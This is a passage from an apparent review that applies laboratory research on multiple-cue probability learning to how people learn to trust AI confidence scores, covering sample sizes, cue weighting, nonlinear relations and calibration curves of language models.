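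RASHNL predicts that how conspicuous a cue is won't affect its weight when it is the only cue, because no other cue competes for attention. Edgell, Neace and colleagues tested this in *Salience in Learning in a Probabilistic Environment* by giving participants a single cue that was either conspicuous or inconspicuous. The mean weights were 0.242 and 0.236, on a scale where 0.5 means that the cue completely controls the responses, as the model predicts. Other experiments in the same paper count against the model. RASHNL gives each cue a single value for how strongly it attracts attention, regardless of what the cue predicts. But when the experimenters swapped which disease a circle pointed to, the weight on shape in one condition fell from 0.153 to 0.041. The way a designer words or draws the outcome may therefore affect how much weight people give a confidence score, and RASHNL has no mechanism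 for this.

The second principle is that people store combinations of cues. A user could therefore learn that a 90% score is reliable for typed documents and unreliable for handwritten ones, which no single weight on the score could represent. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, had already combined stored cases with the error-correction rule and tested the resulting model on an extended version of the invented-patients task. According to Kruschke and Johansen, people make less use of combinations of cues than of single cues that are equally valid. Storing cases can also mislead users when the score is noisy, because a user who remembers one striking failure on a handwritten form may distrust the score on every similar form, even though the failure was one of the errors expected from a 90% score.

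According to the third principle, learning slows when errors are frequent and the learner can't prevent them. To see why this is sensible, suppose a user tracks how often the AI is right when it displays 80%, and after each case moves the estimate by 18% of the error (in plain percentages instead of log odds). If the true figure is 80%, the estimate never settles, because it depends mostly on the last ten or so cases. It varies with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If the user tracked a second score level in the same way, with a true accuracy of 60%, the two estimates would be in the wrong order about one time in six, even after years of use.

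The remedy is to take smaller steps as cases accumulate. *The effect of prediction error on episodic memory encoding* uses a learning rate of 1/t on trial t as the normative solution for its task. With that rate, the estimate is the average of all the outcomes so far, so it becomes steadily more accurate but also hard to change. Suppose the AI has been right on 80% of 400 cases at some score, and then a software update reduces its accuracy at that score to 60%. After another 100 cases, the user's estimate would still be 76%.

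Slower learning should also reduce how much people learn about a score introduced late. Kruschke and Johansen report that their model accounts for weaker learning about information introduced after a delay. If a company adds confidence scores to software its staff have used for a year, they might therefore use the scores less than staff at a company that showed them from the start, even if the scores are equally good and both groups have seen them on the same number of cases.

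It isn't clear that people slow down in this way with AI scores. In *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning*, participants in a noisy environment ignored many errors and were slow to notice real changes, while participants in an unstable environment almost always switched after an error. This is consistent with slowing, although the paper's explanation is that people estimate how noisy and changeable the environment is. *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) modelled how people learned to predict their enjoyment of music from "like" and "dislike" cues, and assumed that the learning rate rises after large errors. Under that assumption, a noisy score would keep the learning rate high, and the user's estimates would never settle. An experiment could test whether learning slows or stays fast by changing the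 AI's accuracy after a few hundred noisy trials and measuring how quickly people noticed.

### How many cases are enough

Even a perfect learner needs enough outcomes. Suppose an AI displays two score levels and is right 60% of the time at one and 80% of the time at the other. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of cases required at each level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

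The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when the levels don't differ. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or a four in five chance of detecting the difference when it exists. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.8,

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 = 78.5

or about 80 cases at each level and 160 in total. Other pairs give very different numbers.

| Accuracy at the lower score | Accuracy at the higher score | Cases needed at each score |
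|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 17 |
| 60% | 80% | 79 |
| 80% | 90% | 197 |
| 70% | 80% | 291 |
| 90% | 95% | 432 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. This is a problem for users of an accurate AI, because most of its scores may correspond to accuracies between 90% and 99%, and few users will see hundreds of verified outcomes at each score. The total also depends on how often each score appears. If an AI uses ten scores equally often, a user needs about 800 cases to see 80 at each.

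A user can learn something useful from fewer than the 80 cases. After 10 cases at each level, the level with 80% accuracy will have more correct answers than the one with 60% about three times in four, and after 20 cases about nine times in ten. A user who only has to choose which answers to double-check could reasonably act on that. The 80 cases are the minimum only for a user who learns about each level separately and wants to be as sure as a scientist would normally be.

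A user who assumes that accuracy follows a straight line in log odds can learn from far fewer cases, because each case then provides information about every confidence level. Suppose a calibrated AI displays 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often. With the same significance and power, and using the usual large-sample approximation, a logistic regression would need roughly 93 cases in total to show that accuracy rises with displayed confidence. Comparing only the 60% and 80% levels would take nearly 400, since three-fifths of the cases would fall at other levels. This advantage disappears if the assumption is wrong, for example if the AI is reliable at 70% and 80% but not at 90%.

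Checking a score against its literal meaning also takes fewer cases than comparing two scores, because the user has only one accuracy to estimate. If the AI displays 80% but is right 60% of the time, a user needs about 36 cases at that level to detect the overstatement.

These numbers help to separate slow learning from scarce data. Someone who can't distinguish the 60% level from the 80% level after 20 cases at each may not be a slow learner, because a statistician with the same 40 cases would detect the difference less than a third of the time. If the person still can't do it after 400 cases at each level, scarce data doesn't explain the failure. Fifty trials were enough for learning in Li and Steyvers's study because the scores for right and wrong answers barely overlapped. With a less informative score, equally capable people might learn little in a similar number of trials.

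The one-cue experiment of Edgell and colleagues allows a rough comparison between how fast people learn and how much data the task requires. One value of the cue predicted a given disease 75% of the time and the other 25%, and detecting that difference takes about 12 cases at each value. Participants' responses settled later, by the third block of 40 trials, but settling on the right proportion also requires more data than detecting a difference. Even with 60 cases, an observed 75% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. So in this very simple task, people on average don't seem to have been much slower than the data required.

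People lose some of the data they see. Edgell and colleagues calculate that if someone misremembers the cue on 20% of trials, a cue that really predicts the outcomes 70/30 appears to predict them 62/38. That raises the number of cases needed at each cue value from about 21 to about 65. Their one-cue result is evidence against memory errors as the reason people give conspicuous cues more weight, but the calculation applies wherever such errors occur. Memory errors should be more common when the outcome arrives weeks after the score, as it does for loans and many diagnoses.

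If scarce data are the problem, a company can pool outcomes across users. A hundred loan officers who have each seen 10 repaid or defaulted loans at a given score have 1,000 cases between them, enough to estimate the score's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. No officer could estimate it that precisely from 10 loans, however well they learned from their errors.

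## Experiments on how closely cue weights follow cue validity

Pooling outcomes helps when data are scarce, but people may learn the wrong weights even from plentiful data. Laboratory tasks can show whether they do, because participants see each outcome within seconds and the experimenter knows the best weights. Experiments since the early 1960s have mostly found that people rank cues correctly within a few dozen trials. Researchers are less sure how closely the sizes of people's weights follow the cues' validities.

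### Three cues and 200 trials

In 1962 Summers had ninth-grade students predict a criterion from three visual cues of different validity. According to Holzworth's summary, the students relied on several cues at once and used each in proportion to its validity throughout the session.

Peterson, Hammond and Summers got a slightly less tidy result in 1965, when 57 people made 200 predictions each.

| | Best possible | Participants |
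|---|---|---|
| Weight on the strongest cue | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Weight on the middle cue | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Weight on the weakest cue | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Achievement | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The participants' average weights were flatter than the best ones, with too little on the strongest cue and slightly too much on the weakest, but this did almost no harm. If the cues were uncorrelated, the average weights have a matching score (G) of 0.99, and by the lens model equation a perfectly consistent person using them would have an achievement of 0.82. Someone with the best weights but a consistency of 0.90 would achieve only 0.75. So on these averages, the flattening lowered achievement by about 0.01 and the inconsistency by about 0.08.

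The weights were in the right order early on, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap after the first 40 trials. In another experiment that year, the same researchers had 29 nurses learn three cues, one of them useless. The nurses ranked the cues correctly within 20 trials. After 100 trials, the researchers swapped the validities of the best cue and the useless one, and the nurses' weights didn't reach the new order until the third block of 20 trials after the swap. Learned irrelevance may have contributed to the delay, but the nurses also had to unlearn their reliance on the old best cue.

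Small differences between cues' correct weights are harder to learn than large ones. Uhl showed this in 1963 by having 80 undergraduates learn to predict a criterion from cues that predicted it perfectly. After 150 trials, performance was worst when the correct weights differed slightly, a little better when they were equal, and much better when they differed a lot.

### What the averages hide

Individually, Peterson's participants seem to have done worse than the average weights imply. Their judgments correlated about 0.85 with the best predictions. In the lens model this correlation equals G × Rs, so with a consistency (Rs) of 0.90, a typical participant's G was nearer 0.94 than 0.99. This estimate is rough because both the correlation and the consistency are averages.

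This could happen in a hypothetical group where three-quarters of the members use exactly the best weights and the other quarter use 0.14, 0.33 and 0.33. The group's average weights are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, the same as in the experiment, and its mean G is 0.94. But no member has these mildly flattened weights, and the members who depart from the best weights give the best cue less weight than either of the others. A company whose staff give an AI score slightly too little weight on average could be in the same position, and it would then need to find the few people who barely use the score.

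Even one person's weights can be an average over different rules. Azuma and Cronbach concluded in 1966 that people split a task into parts and find a separate rule for each, so overall correlations between cues and responses are a first approximation at best. In 1976, Armelius and Armelius asked 100 people how they had made their predictions in a two-cue task. Different rules for different combinations of cue values were described by 46 people, while 7 described a single rule and 47 gave incomplete or inconsistent descriptions. The people with several rules performed best.

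### Learning under noise

In 1966 Uhl varied the noise in the task by setting R², the share of the variation in the criterion that the cues could explain, at 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0. Participants had 360 trials with three cues. Their performance rose linearly with R².

If achievement is proportional to R², it falls faster than the best possible achievement, which is R. Someone who achieves 0.90 without noise would then achieve 0.30 when R² is 0.33, although 0.57 is possible. Noise lowers the maximum, and people also fall further short of it.

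Falling consistency would explain the extra loss. In a 1966 experiment by Dudycha and Naylor, 60 people learned two-cue tasks, and their consistency stayed close to the task's predictability. If consistency (Rs) equals predictability (Re), achievement is proportional to Re² under the lens model equation, which is the relation Uhl found. Uhl's participants also spread their predictions too widely. People may be trying to reproduce the variation they see in the outcomes, but accurate predictions should vary less than outcomes.

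*Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity* (2016) directly measured which information people chose to look at. On each of 400 trials, two computer players divided tokens among three boxes, and the player ahead in at least two boxes supposedly won. The participant opened one box and then guessed the winner. Two of the boxes were useless for predicting the winner. The third predicted it 75%, 85%, 95% or 100% of the time, depending on the participant.

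For some participants, having more tokens in the useful box pointed to the winner. When that box's validity was 95% or 100%, these participants quickly came to open it more often. At 85% and 75%, they opened it more often than the one time in three expected by chance, but they improved little over the session. A shortage of data can't explain the lack of improvement. Participants had 400 trials, and by the formula for comparing two proportions in the previous section, telling a 75% box from a 50% box takes about 55 looks at each, or 165 for all three. They knew that some boxes were more useful than others, but many apparently didn't settle on the best one.

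In 1972 Brehmer and Lindberg found that people responded faster when the noise in a task increased than when it decreased. If this holds for AI scores, users will notice sooner when the scores become less reliable than when they become more reliable.

Feedback can also be noisy. For example, a hospital may record the wrong diagnosis, so that a correct AI answer counts as an error. Connolly and Miklausich tested three levels of such feedback errors in 1973 and found that more errors worsened performance, mainly by making people less consistent.

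### Strong responses to weak cues

Experiments with a single cue make it easier to see how strongly people respond to it, because people have no other cues to weigh. In 1968 Naylor and Clark gave nine groups of ten undergraduates 200 trials each, with cue validities from −0.80 to 0.80. When the validity was positive, the correlation between the cue and the responses exceeded it, and the excess was larger for weaker cues.

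If someone predicts from a single cue with perfect consistency, their predictions have a correlation of 1 with it, whatever its validity, so a high correlation isn't a mistake in itself. What matters is the size of the predictions. In standard units, the best prediction is the cue value multiplied by the validity. If a cue with a validity of 0.45 is two standard deviations above average, the prediction should be only 0.9 standard deviations above average.

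In 1970, Brehmer and Lindberg examined the size of people's responses separately from their consistency. Their 54 undergraduates learned cues with validities of 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. Relative to the size of their responses, participants were equally consistent at all three validities. But they made more extreme predictions from the weaker cues, and this accounted for the excess correlation.

If someone ignores validity and always multiplies the cue by 0.90, their mean squared error in standard units, without response noise, is 1 − 2 × 0.90 × validity + 0.90².

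| Validity | Error with the best multiplier | Error with a multiplier of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.45 |

A person who ignores the cue and always predicts the average has an error of 1.00. Reacting twice as strongly as the cue's validity justifies produces the same error, and reacting more strongly than that is worse than ignoring the cue. The lens model equation doesn't measure this loss because it ignores errors of scale.

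These results are hard to reconcile with the error-correction rule, which should bring weights close to those of a least-squares regression. In a 1976 experiment with 16 undergraduates, Brehmer again found responses that were too steep when validity was low, and concluded that participants weren't using the least-squares criterion.

In yes/no tasks the pattern can reverse. In a 1969 experiment by Björkman, 50 students predicted a two-valued outcome from a two-valued cue. On average, they relied too much on cues of high validity and too little on cues of low validity. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) reports data that fit this finding. In one task, students used a figure's shape and the direction of its bars to predict which way an arrow would point. Bar direction had a validity of 0.60 and shape 0.36. Among students who received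 only outcome feedback, bar direction changed how often they chose a given arrow by about 65 percentage points in the last 100 of 300 trials, and shape changed it by about 17.

These weights differ more between cues than the validities do, but Castellan's students weren't necessarily making a mistake. When each prediction is either "left" or "right", the best policy in this task is to follow the stronger cue every time, because the weaker cue can't improve the choice. Students who followed the weaker cue on some trials lost accuracy.

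### Irrelevant cues

The best weight for an irrelevant cue is zero. Castellan (1973) had 595 undergraduates make 400 predictions from one useful cue and varying numbers of irrelevant ones. According to Holzworth's summary, the number of irrelevant cues affected performance, though the effect shrank over the trials without disappearing. Performance suffered most when the useful cue had moderate validity.

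The 1972 data seem to contradict this. In that experiment's other task, shape was useless and bar direction had a validity of 0.64. With outcome feedback only, shape changed students' average responses by 3 to 4 percentage points in the first 100 trials and by less than 1 point in the last 100. But students got only 74% right in the last 100 trials, while always following bar direction would have given them about 82%.

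Averaging may explain part of the discrepancy. An irrelevant cue has no correct direction, so some students may take a square to mean "left" and others "right". Their responses cancel in the average even though each student is using the cue. Castellan and Edgell's 1973 model fits this possibility. On each trial, a person first picks which cue or pattern to rely on and then picks a response to it. They tested the model on 512 undergraduates and found that people attended to both cues even when one had zero validity. In such a model, a useless cue keeps people from following the useful one on some trials.

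Researchers have offered several explanations for why people use weak and irrelevant cues.

Noise in responding is the simplest explanation for cue weights that don't match cue validity. Even random answers will correlate slightly with a cue by chance, so over 100 trials the estimated weight on a cue that someone ignores will typically differ from zero by about 0.08. But because noise shrinks all real weights together, it can't explain why participants in Peterson and colleagues' study gave the weakest cue more weight than its validity justified.

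People may also be adjusting their weights towards the average. In the first 20 trials, a useless cue will have a correlation with the outcome stronger than 0.23, in either direction, about a third of the time. Someone who knows that early evidence is this unreliable could sensibly assume that the cues are more alike than they look, and so give more weight to the weakest cue and less to the strongest. This reasoning becomes less justified with more trials. After 400, a useless cue will exceed a correlation of only 0.05 about a third of the time, but irrelevant cues still affected performance at that stage in Castellan's 1973 experiment.

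Better evidence that people divide their attention comes from a 2009 experiment by Little and Lewandowsky, described in *Global Cue Inconsistency Diminishes Learning of Cue Validity*. Two features of an object determined its category, and two others were irrelevant to it but correlated with each other. The feedback followed the rule every time for some participants and only 75% of the time for others. Participants then filled in missing features. Those who had received the noisy feedback did better, while those who had received perfect feedback were close to chance. The noise had apparently led people to pay more attention to the irrelevant features.

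Learning two relations at once can also make people treat them more alike. In 1973 Brehmer had 96 high-school students learn pairs of single-cue tasks concurrently. They responded differently to the two cues, but the difference was smaller than when students learned the same tasks one at a time. The weaker cue also interfered with the stronger one more than the stronger did with the weaker, as flattened weights would require.

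Finally, people may be looking for a rule that predicts every outcome. Peterson and Ulehla tested this in 1965 by having 21 people throw a die to generate the outcomes, which made a hidden pattern implausible. These people chose the more likely outcome more often than 21 others who saw prearranged sequences. In a noisy task, even a good cue keeps failing, and each failure gives someone searching for a perfect rule a reason to try an irrelevant cue.

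Telling people that a task is uncertain doesn't seem to stop the search. In 1976 Brehmer, Kuylenstierna and Liljergren gave four groups of nine students different amounts of information about the uncertainty and how to handle it. The groups did equally well and changed their rules equally often. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore do little to stop users looking for a reason behind every error.

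### Why outcomes alone teach slowly

An outcome shows how far off a prediction was, but not why. If a perfectly consistent person used the average weights from the experiment by Peterson and colleagues, and the cues were uncorrelated and equally variable, the wrong weights would cause only about 5% of the person's squared error. The other 95% would be noise that no weights could remove. Each outcome therefore contains very little information about which weight to change.

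In 1965, Todd and Hammond tested an alternative to outcome feedback on the 72 undergraduates who judged circles, chords and pointers. One group received only outcome feedback, another saw how strongly they were relying on each cue and how valid it was, and a third received both. Comparing their own weights with the validities helped participants more than seeing the outcomes, and adding outcome feedback brought no further gain.

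Outcome feedback can do harm. Hammond, Summers and Deane found in 1973 that people given information about the task did worse if they also saw the outcome of every trial. Schmitt, Coyle and King found in a 1976 study of 160 undergraduates that outcome feedback lowered consistency, while information about the task improved matching. This is likely because people adjust their weights after errors that are only noise.

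But removing outcome feedback doesn't correct overly strong responses. Brehmer and Lindberg found in 1971 that students' predictions followed the cue more steeply after feedback stopped than before.

Information about the weights has helped less in yes/no tasks. Castellan gave some of the 972 students periodic messages showing the cues' validities, the students' own weights, or both. Overall, no type of message improved performance compared with outcome feedback alone. Students who had one useless cue learned faster at first if messages based on recent trials showed its validity, but this advantage was gone by the last 100 trials. Showing users how they weigh an AI's score might therefore help more when they estimate a quantity, such as the share of a loan that a borrower will repay, than when they accept or reject an answer.

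### How much people know about their weights

People can be aware of what they have learned even when their cue weights are imperfect. *Learning in a changing environment* reports three experiments in which participants responded to both sudden and gradual changes in the cues and had good insight into what they had learned. This contradicts earlier claims that people learn such tasks without awareness. Rolison also found that people with better explicit knowledge of the cues tended to perform better.

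In a 1973 study by Brehmer and Qvarnström, 60 undergraduates made fictitious medical diagnoses. The weights they said they gave the cues closely matched the weights in their judgments, but they couldn't work out the best weights from experience. The same year, Armelius and Armelius asked 42 undergraduates to reproduce the relations they had learned. Most of the validities they reproduced were roughly right, but when the cues were uncorrelated, they greatly overestimated the validity of the useless one. People may therefore at least sometimes use an irrelevant cue because they falsely believe it is valid, and an accurate description of the cue could correct that belief.

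### When people are told the validities

If learning were the only obstacle, people who know the validities from the start should weigh the cues correctly. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to propose theories of decision-making, run online experiments and revise the theories. In one run, 250 people judged which of two products was better, based on the verdicts of several experts. The screen showed each expert's accuracy, and participants received no feedback after individual trials.

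In the most successful theory, each expert's weight is their stated accuracy raised to a power that differs between people. With a power of 0, all experts count equally. With a power of 1, their weights are proportional to their stated accuracies, and with a very high power, almost all the weight goes to the expert with the highest stated accuracy. On data from an earlier study that the system hadn't used to develop the theory, the theory's mean squared error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for proportional weights.

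If the experts' errors are independent, the best weight on each expert is the log odds of that expert being right, which Jagadish and colleagues also use as their benchmark. Weights proportional to accuracy differ much too little between experts. The table gives each weight relative to that of the expert who is right 90% of the time.

| Stated accuracy | Power 0 | Power 1 | Power 4 | Log odds (best) |
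|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Suppose the 90% expert prefers product A, and the 70% and 60% experts prefer product B. Weights proportional to validity favour B, because the 70% and 60% experts' weights of 0.78 and 0.67 add up to more than the 90% expert's weight of 1. But if A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is a 72% chance that A is better. To weigh these experts almost perfectly, a person would need to raise each validity to a power of about 4.

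The study doesn't establish what power people typically use, because it drew its simulated participants' powers from a range and compared the simulated group with the real one, without fitting a power to each person. It does suggest that showing people a cue's validity doesn't ensure that they will weight the cue in proportion to it, let alone optimally.

### The prediction for AI confidence

The experiments with graded cue validities suggest that people's responses vary less with validity than they should. If the same is true of AI confidence, users will react too little to differences in a good system's confidence scores and too much to differences in a poor system's.

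Suppose that an AI at one company is right 60% of the time when it displays 60% confidence and 90% of the time when it displays 90%. A poorer system at another company is right 52% and 61% of the time at the same scores. On the log-odds scale, the correct confidence sensitivities are 1 for the good system and 0.2 for the poor one. Suppose users' sensitivities were 0.7 and 0.4 instead, with baseline trust at zero in both cases. Users of the good system would then perceive a difference in accuracy of about 25 percentage points between the two scores, when the real difference is 30. Users of the poor system would perceive a difference of about 17 points, when the real one is 9.

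None of the experiments behind this prediction used an AI score, and Björkman and Castellan's results with yes/no responses make its second half less certain. Users who estimate how likely an answer is to be right give a graded response, so they may overreact to a score that predicts poorly. Users who only accept or reject answers may underuse it. A fair test would record both the estimate and the decision, and would give the same people a good system and a poor one.

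## Experiments on negative and nonlinear relations

In most of the experiments described so far, the criterion rose linearly with the cue. People learn other relations more slowly, and hardly learn some at all. This could matter for AI confidence, because a system's accuracy may rise with its confidence score over one range, stay level over another, and fall near the top.

### Negative relations

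In 1965 Björkman had twelve-year-olds predict the length of one line from the length of another. The relation between the lengths was positive for one group and negative for the other. The group with the positive relation learned significantly better, and it also did better on new lengths, both between the training lengths and beyond them.

Naylor and Clark found a similar difference in their 1968 experiment with undergraduates. When the validity was negative, people's responses consistently followed the cue less closely than the criterion did. Naylor and Clark attributed this to people generally thinking of two related things as rising together.

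A second cue may make negative relations harder to learn. Holzworth reports that Schmitt and Dudycha gave 80 undergraduates two-cue tasks in 1975, and that those whose cues had negative validities didn't learn the tasks.

Two other studies suggest that the handicap is smaller. Eisler and Spolander found in 1970 that sixth graders performed about equally well on positive and negative linear relations, but with only seven children in each group, a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. In 1973 Brehmer taught single-cue tasks to 96 high-school students. They learned positive relations faster than negative ones, but their final performance depended only on the correlation between the cue and the criterion. This suggests that in single-cue tasks, a negative sign mainly slows learning.

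In 1974, Slovic found one reason for the delay. Suppose a cue and a criterion both run from 1 to 9, and the criterion is always 10 minus the cue. A learner who expects the two to match sees a cue of 5 followed by a criterion of 5, and a cue of 4 followed by a criterion of 6, and concludes that this is about right. Only extreme values clearly contradict the expectation. When Slovic removed the middle values from a negative task, people learned it much more easily.

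Similarly, in the log-odds model of AI confidence, outcomes at scores near 50% barely change a user's confidence sensitivity. If an AI's confidence were reversed, users would probably take longest to notice if most of its scores were near 50%. Li and Steyvers tested people on an AI with reversed confidence, and a later section gives their results.

### Nonlinear relations

In 1965 Hammond and Summers gave 30 people two cues, one related linearly to the criterion and the other nonlinearly. Each cue alone predicted the criterion only partly, but the two together predicted it perfectly, so people could succeed fully only by using the nonlinear relation. They improved both overall and in their use of the nonlinear cue, and how well they did depended on what the instructions told them about the task.

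Summers and Hammond followed this up in 1966 with 90 people. They varied how much of the criterion's variation came from a nonlinear relation and gave people one of three levels of information about the task. Both factors affected people's accuracy and how much they relied on each cue. Part of the difficulty may therefore be that people don't consider a curved relation until someone suggests one.

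A 1976 experiment by Steinmann is consistent with this. Its 24 undergraduates learned three tasks. In the hardest, the criterion fell steadily as one cue rose, followed a U-shaped curve with another cue and an inverted U with the third. Everyone received statistical information about the task, and some also received information about their own judgments. Both groups performed very well on all three tasks, which Steinmann hadn't expected. No group saw only outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the information helped.

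People can also learn nonlinear relations from long experience. In 1969 Summers, Summers and Karkau showed undergraduates slides of simulated blood cells and had them predict each cell's age from two visual features. The rule relating the features to age was linear, multiplicative or exponential, depending on the group. People tended to use a linear rule at first, whatever the true one was. Over 640 trials they made increasingly valid use of the nonlinear part, and their judgments generally came to fit their own group's rule best.

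That is nearly 13 times as many trials as Li and Steyvers gave participants in *Learning to Trust*. Each outcome was also an age, so every trial showed people a point on or near the curve, whereas an AI user with only right/wrong feedback has to average many outcomes at the same score to locate one point. AI users would therefore probably need more trials than these experiments used.

People can have trouble applying a rule even after they have found it. In 1971 Brehmer had people assign numbers to lines according to four rules. They were most skilled with the rising linear rule, less so with the falling linear rule and least with the two U-shaped rules. In a later experiment, Brehmer and Svensson found some improvement with practice but couldn't attribute it to feedback. A user who knows that an AI's accuracy falls at the top of its confidence scale might therefore still apply that knowledge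 inconsistently.

### Do people test hypotheses in a fixed order?

Brehmer proposed in 1974 that people come to a task with a ranked set of hypotheses about how a cue and a criterion might be related. They try the strongest one first, a rising straight line. If the outcomes seem to contradict it, they try a falling line and then curves.

He tested this in five experiments, which Holzworth summarises. The first three measured how readily people thought of each relation, by having them estimate and produce examples. In the fourth, people learned the relations at rates consistent with those measurements. In the fifth, people reported which hypotheses they were testing, and the hypotheses came in the predicted order. These measures are quite different, so their agreement is good evidence that people expect some relations more than others.

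The evidence that people choose from a fixed list of rules is weaker. In 1975 Brehmer gave 20 undergraduates tasks with J-shaped relations. His model implied that they shouldn't be able to learn these tasks, but they did. He suggested either that the list contained J-shaped rules that earlier studies had missed or that people construct hypotheses as they go.

The account also doesn't explain how people decide that a hypothesis has failed. *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, by Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, criticises it for this and for not explaining how people choose the slope and height of a line they are testing. The first omission matters most in noisy tasks, where even a correct hypothesis makes many wrong predictions. In a 1976 experiment, Brehmer found that people testing a hypothesis used the same amount of information whatever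 the cue's validity. A user who does this with AI scores will check too few cases when the score is a weak cue.

Busemeyer and colleagues propose a model in which people learn associations between cue values and outcomes instead of explicit rules. A cue value of 70 activates the learner's memory for 70 most strongly, for 68 and 72 somewhat less, and for distant values hardly at all. After the learner sees the outcome, an error-correction rule adjusts the links between the activated cue values and the possible outcomes. Smooth relations are easier to learn than jagged ones because what a person learns at 70 also helps at 72. Such a model has difficulty explaining why people tend to extrapolate in a straight line beyond the range they have seen.

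In *A rational model of function learning*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) argue that learning by rules and learning by similarity are two views of the same solution. Their model represents a person's expectations as probabilities over possible relations and revises those probabilities in light of the data. Such a learner can consider several shapes at once and believe some more strongly than others, unlike someone working through Brehmer's list one shape at a time.

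All these accounts allow for the finding that some shapes are harder to learn than others. Busemeyer and colleagues rank the shapes, from easiest to hardest, as rising lines, rising curves, falling relations, relations that change direction and repeating waves. The errors that Lucas and colleagues collected from earlier experiments follow this order less closely. The table compares people's average error on each shape with their error on a rising line in the same experiment.

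| Relation | Experiment | Error relative to a rising line |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve, always rising | DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel | 1.5 times |
| Quadratic curve, changes direction once | Byun | 1.6 times |
| Quadratic curve, changes direction once | DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel | 2.4 times |
| S-shaped curve, always rising | Byun | 2.6 times |
| Repeating waves | Byun | 3.8 times |

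The S-shaped curve never falls and is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. People did at least as badly on it as on the quadratic curves. This suggests that a flat stretch may be about as hard to learn as a change of direction, though comparisons between experiments are rough.

Very different models can reproduce such differences in difficulty, so the errors don't show which model is right. Letting expectations accumulate from one person to the next is a better way to see what people expect. In an experiment by Kalish and others that Lucas and colleagues describe, people formed chains in which each person learned a relation from the previous person's answers. Some chains started with a rising line and others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. All tended to end up at the same rising line, on which the predicted value equals the cue, though falling lines often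 persisted for a while first.

If the cue is an AI's displayed confidence and the prediction is its accuracy, that line describes a perfectly calibrated system. The result suggests that people would tend to take a score literally even if it weren't labelled "confidence", though the cues in the experiment weren't confidence scores.

### Three curves an AI might produce

Researchers check calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots observed accuracy against displayed confidence. The table shows three invented systems, each of which gives five confidence scores equally often.

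| Displayed confidence | Overconfident but rising | Flat from 70% | Falling at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% right | 50% right | 50% right |
| 60% | 55% right | 60% right | 60% right |
| 70% | 60% right | 70% right | 70% right |
| 80% | 65% right | 70% right | 80% right |
| 90% | 70% right | 70% right | 60% right |

The overconfident system should be the easiest to learn. Its accuracy rises linearly with its stated confidence, so users start with the right kind of hypothesis and only have to learn a shallower slope. The relation is also nearly linear on the log-odds scale, with a correct confidence sensitivity between 0.4 and 0.5. Users' most likely mistake is to respond too strongly to the system's confidence, as people do with weak cues in the laboratory.

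For the flat system, the closest laboratory results are on S-shaped and other rising curves, which people find moderately hard to learn. If a user keeps assuming a straight line, the best-fitting one gives accuracies of 54%, 59%, 64%, 69% and 74%, all within 6 percentage points of the true values. But this user will think an answer scored 90% is 10 points more likely to be right than one scored 70%, when both are equally likely to be right. By the earlier formula, the user would need about 290 cases at each score to rule out a difference of that size.

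The falling system should be the hardest to learn, because its accuracy rises with confidence up to 80% and then falls. The best-fitting straight line gives accuracies of 56%, 60%, 64%, 68% and 72%, so a user who relies on it trusts the 90% answers most, although they are less accurate than the 70% and 80% answers. A user who has seen only scores up to 80% would probably make the same mistake, by assuming that accuracy keeps rising.

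The J-shaped tasks are the closest laboratory match to this curve, which looks like an upside-down J with a long rise and a short hook at one end. De Klerk and Vroon found in 1974 that people learned J-shaped relations more easily than U-shaped ones, which is mildly encouraging. But in the J-shaped tasks that Brehmer's students mastered, the cue had a correlation of 0.90 with the criterion. The task is much noisier with the falling AI system. Even someone who knew the true accuracy at every score would make predictions that correlate only 0.21 with whether the AI is right.

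Training might help people learn the falling curve. Busemeyer and colleagues report that people learned quadratic and wave-shaped relations better when the cue values came in increasing order than in random order, but order made no difference for rising lines. A company could therefore show new staff its past cases sorted by score, with enough cases at each score to make the drop at 90% visible.

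### Which curves real systems produce

Recent calibration studies report overconfidence far more often than accuracy that falls as confidence rises, although none of the studies discussed here counts how often each pattern occurs. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorted the answers of several language models into ten confidence levels and found that every model was overconfident.

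Other studies describe confidence scores that vary little. In *NOVA* (2026), models that had not received the paper's calibration training often stated confidence near 100% even when their accuracy was low, and rarely gave lower scores. In *CALIBER* (2026), the scores from one comparison method all fell into one or two levels, too few to draw a curve. Users of such systems may have hardly any relation between confidence and accuracy to learn, whatever its shape.

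*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) has data on how accuracy changes near the top of the scale. Five language models answered 300 yes/no questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events after their training data ended. The table converts Nel's error rates into accuracy.

| Model | All answers | Confidence above 70% | Above 80% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
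| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64% | 75% | 76% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 73% | 77% | 79% |
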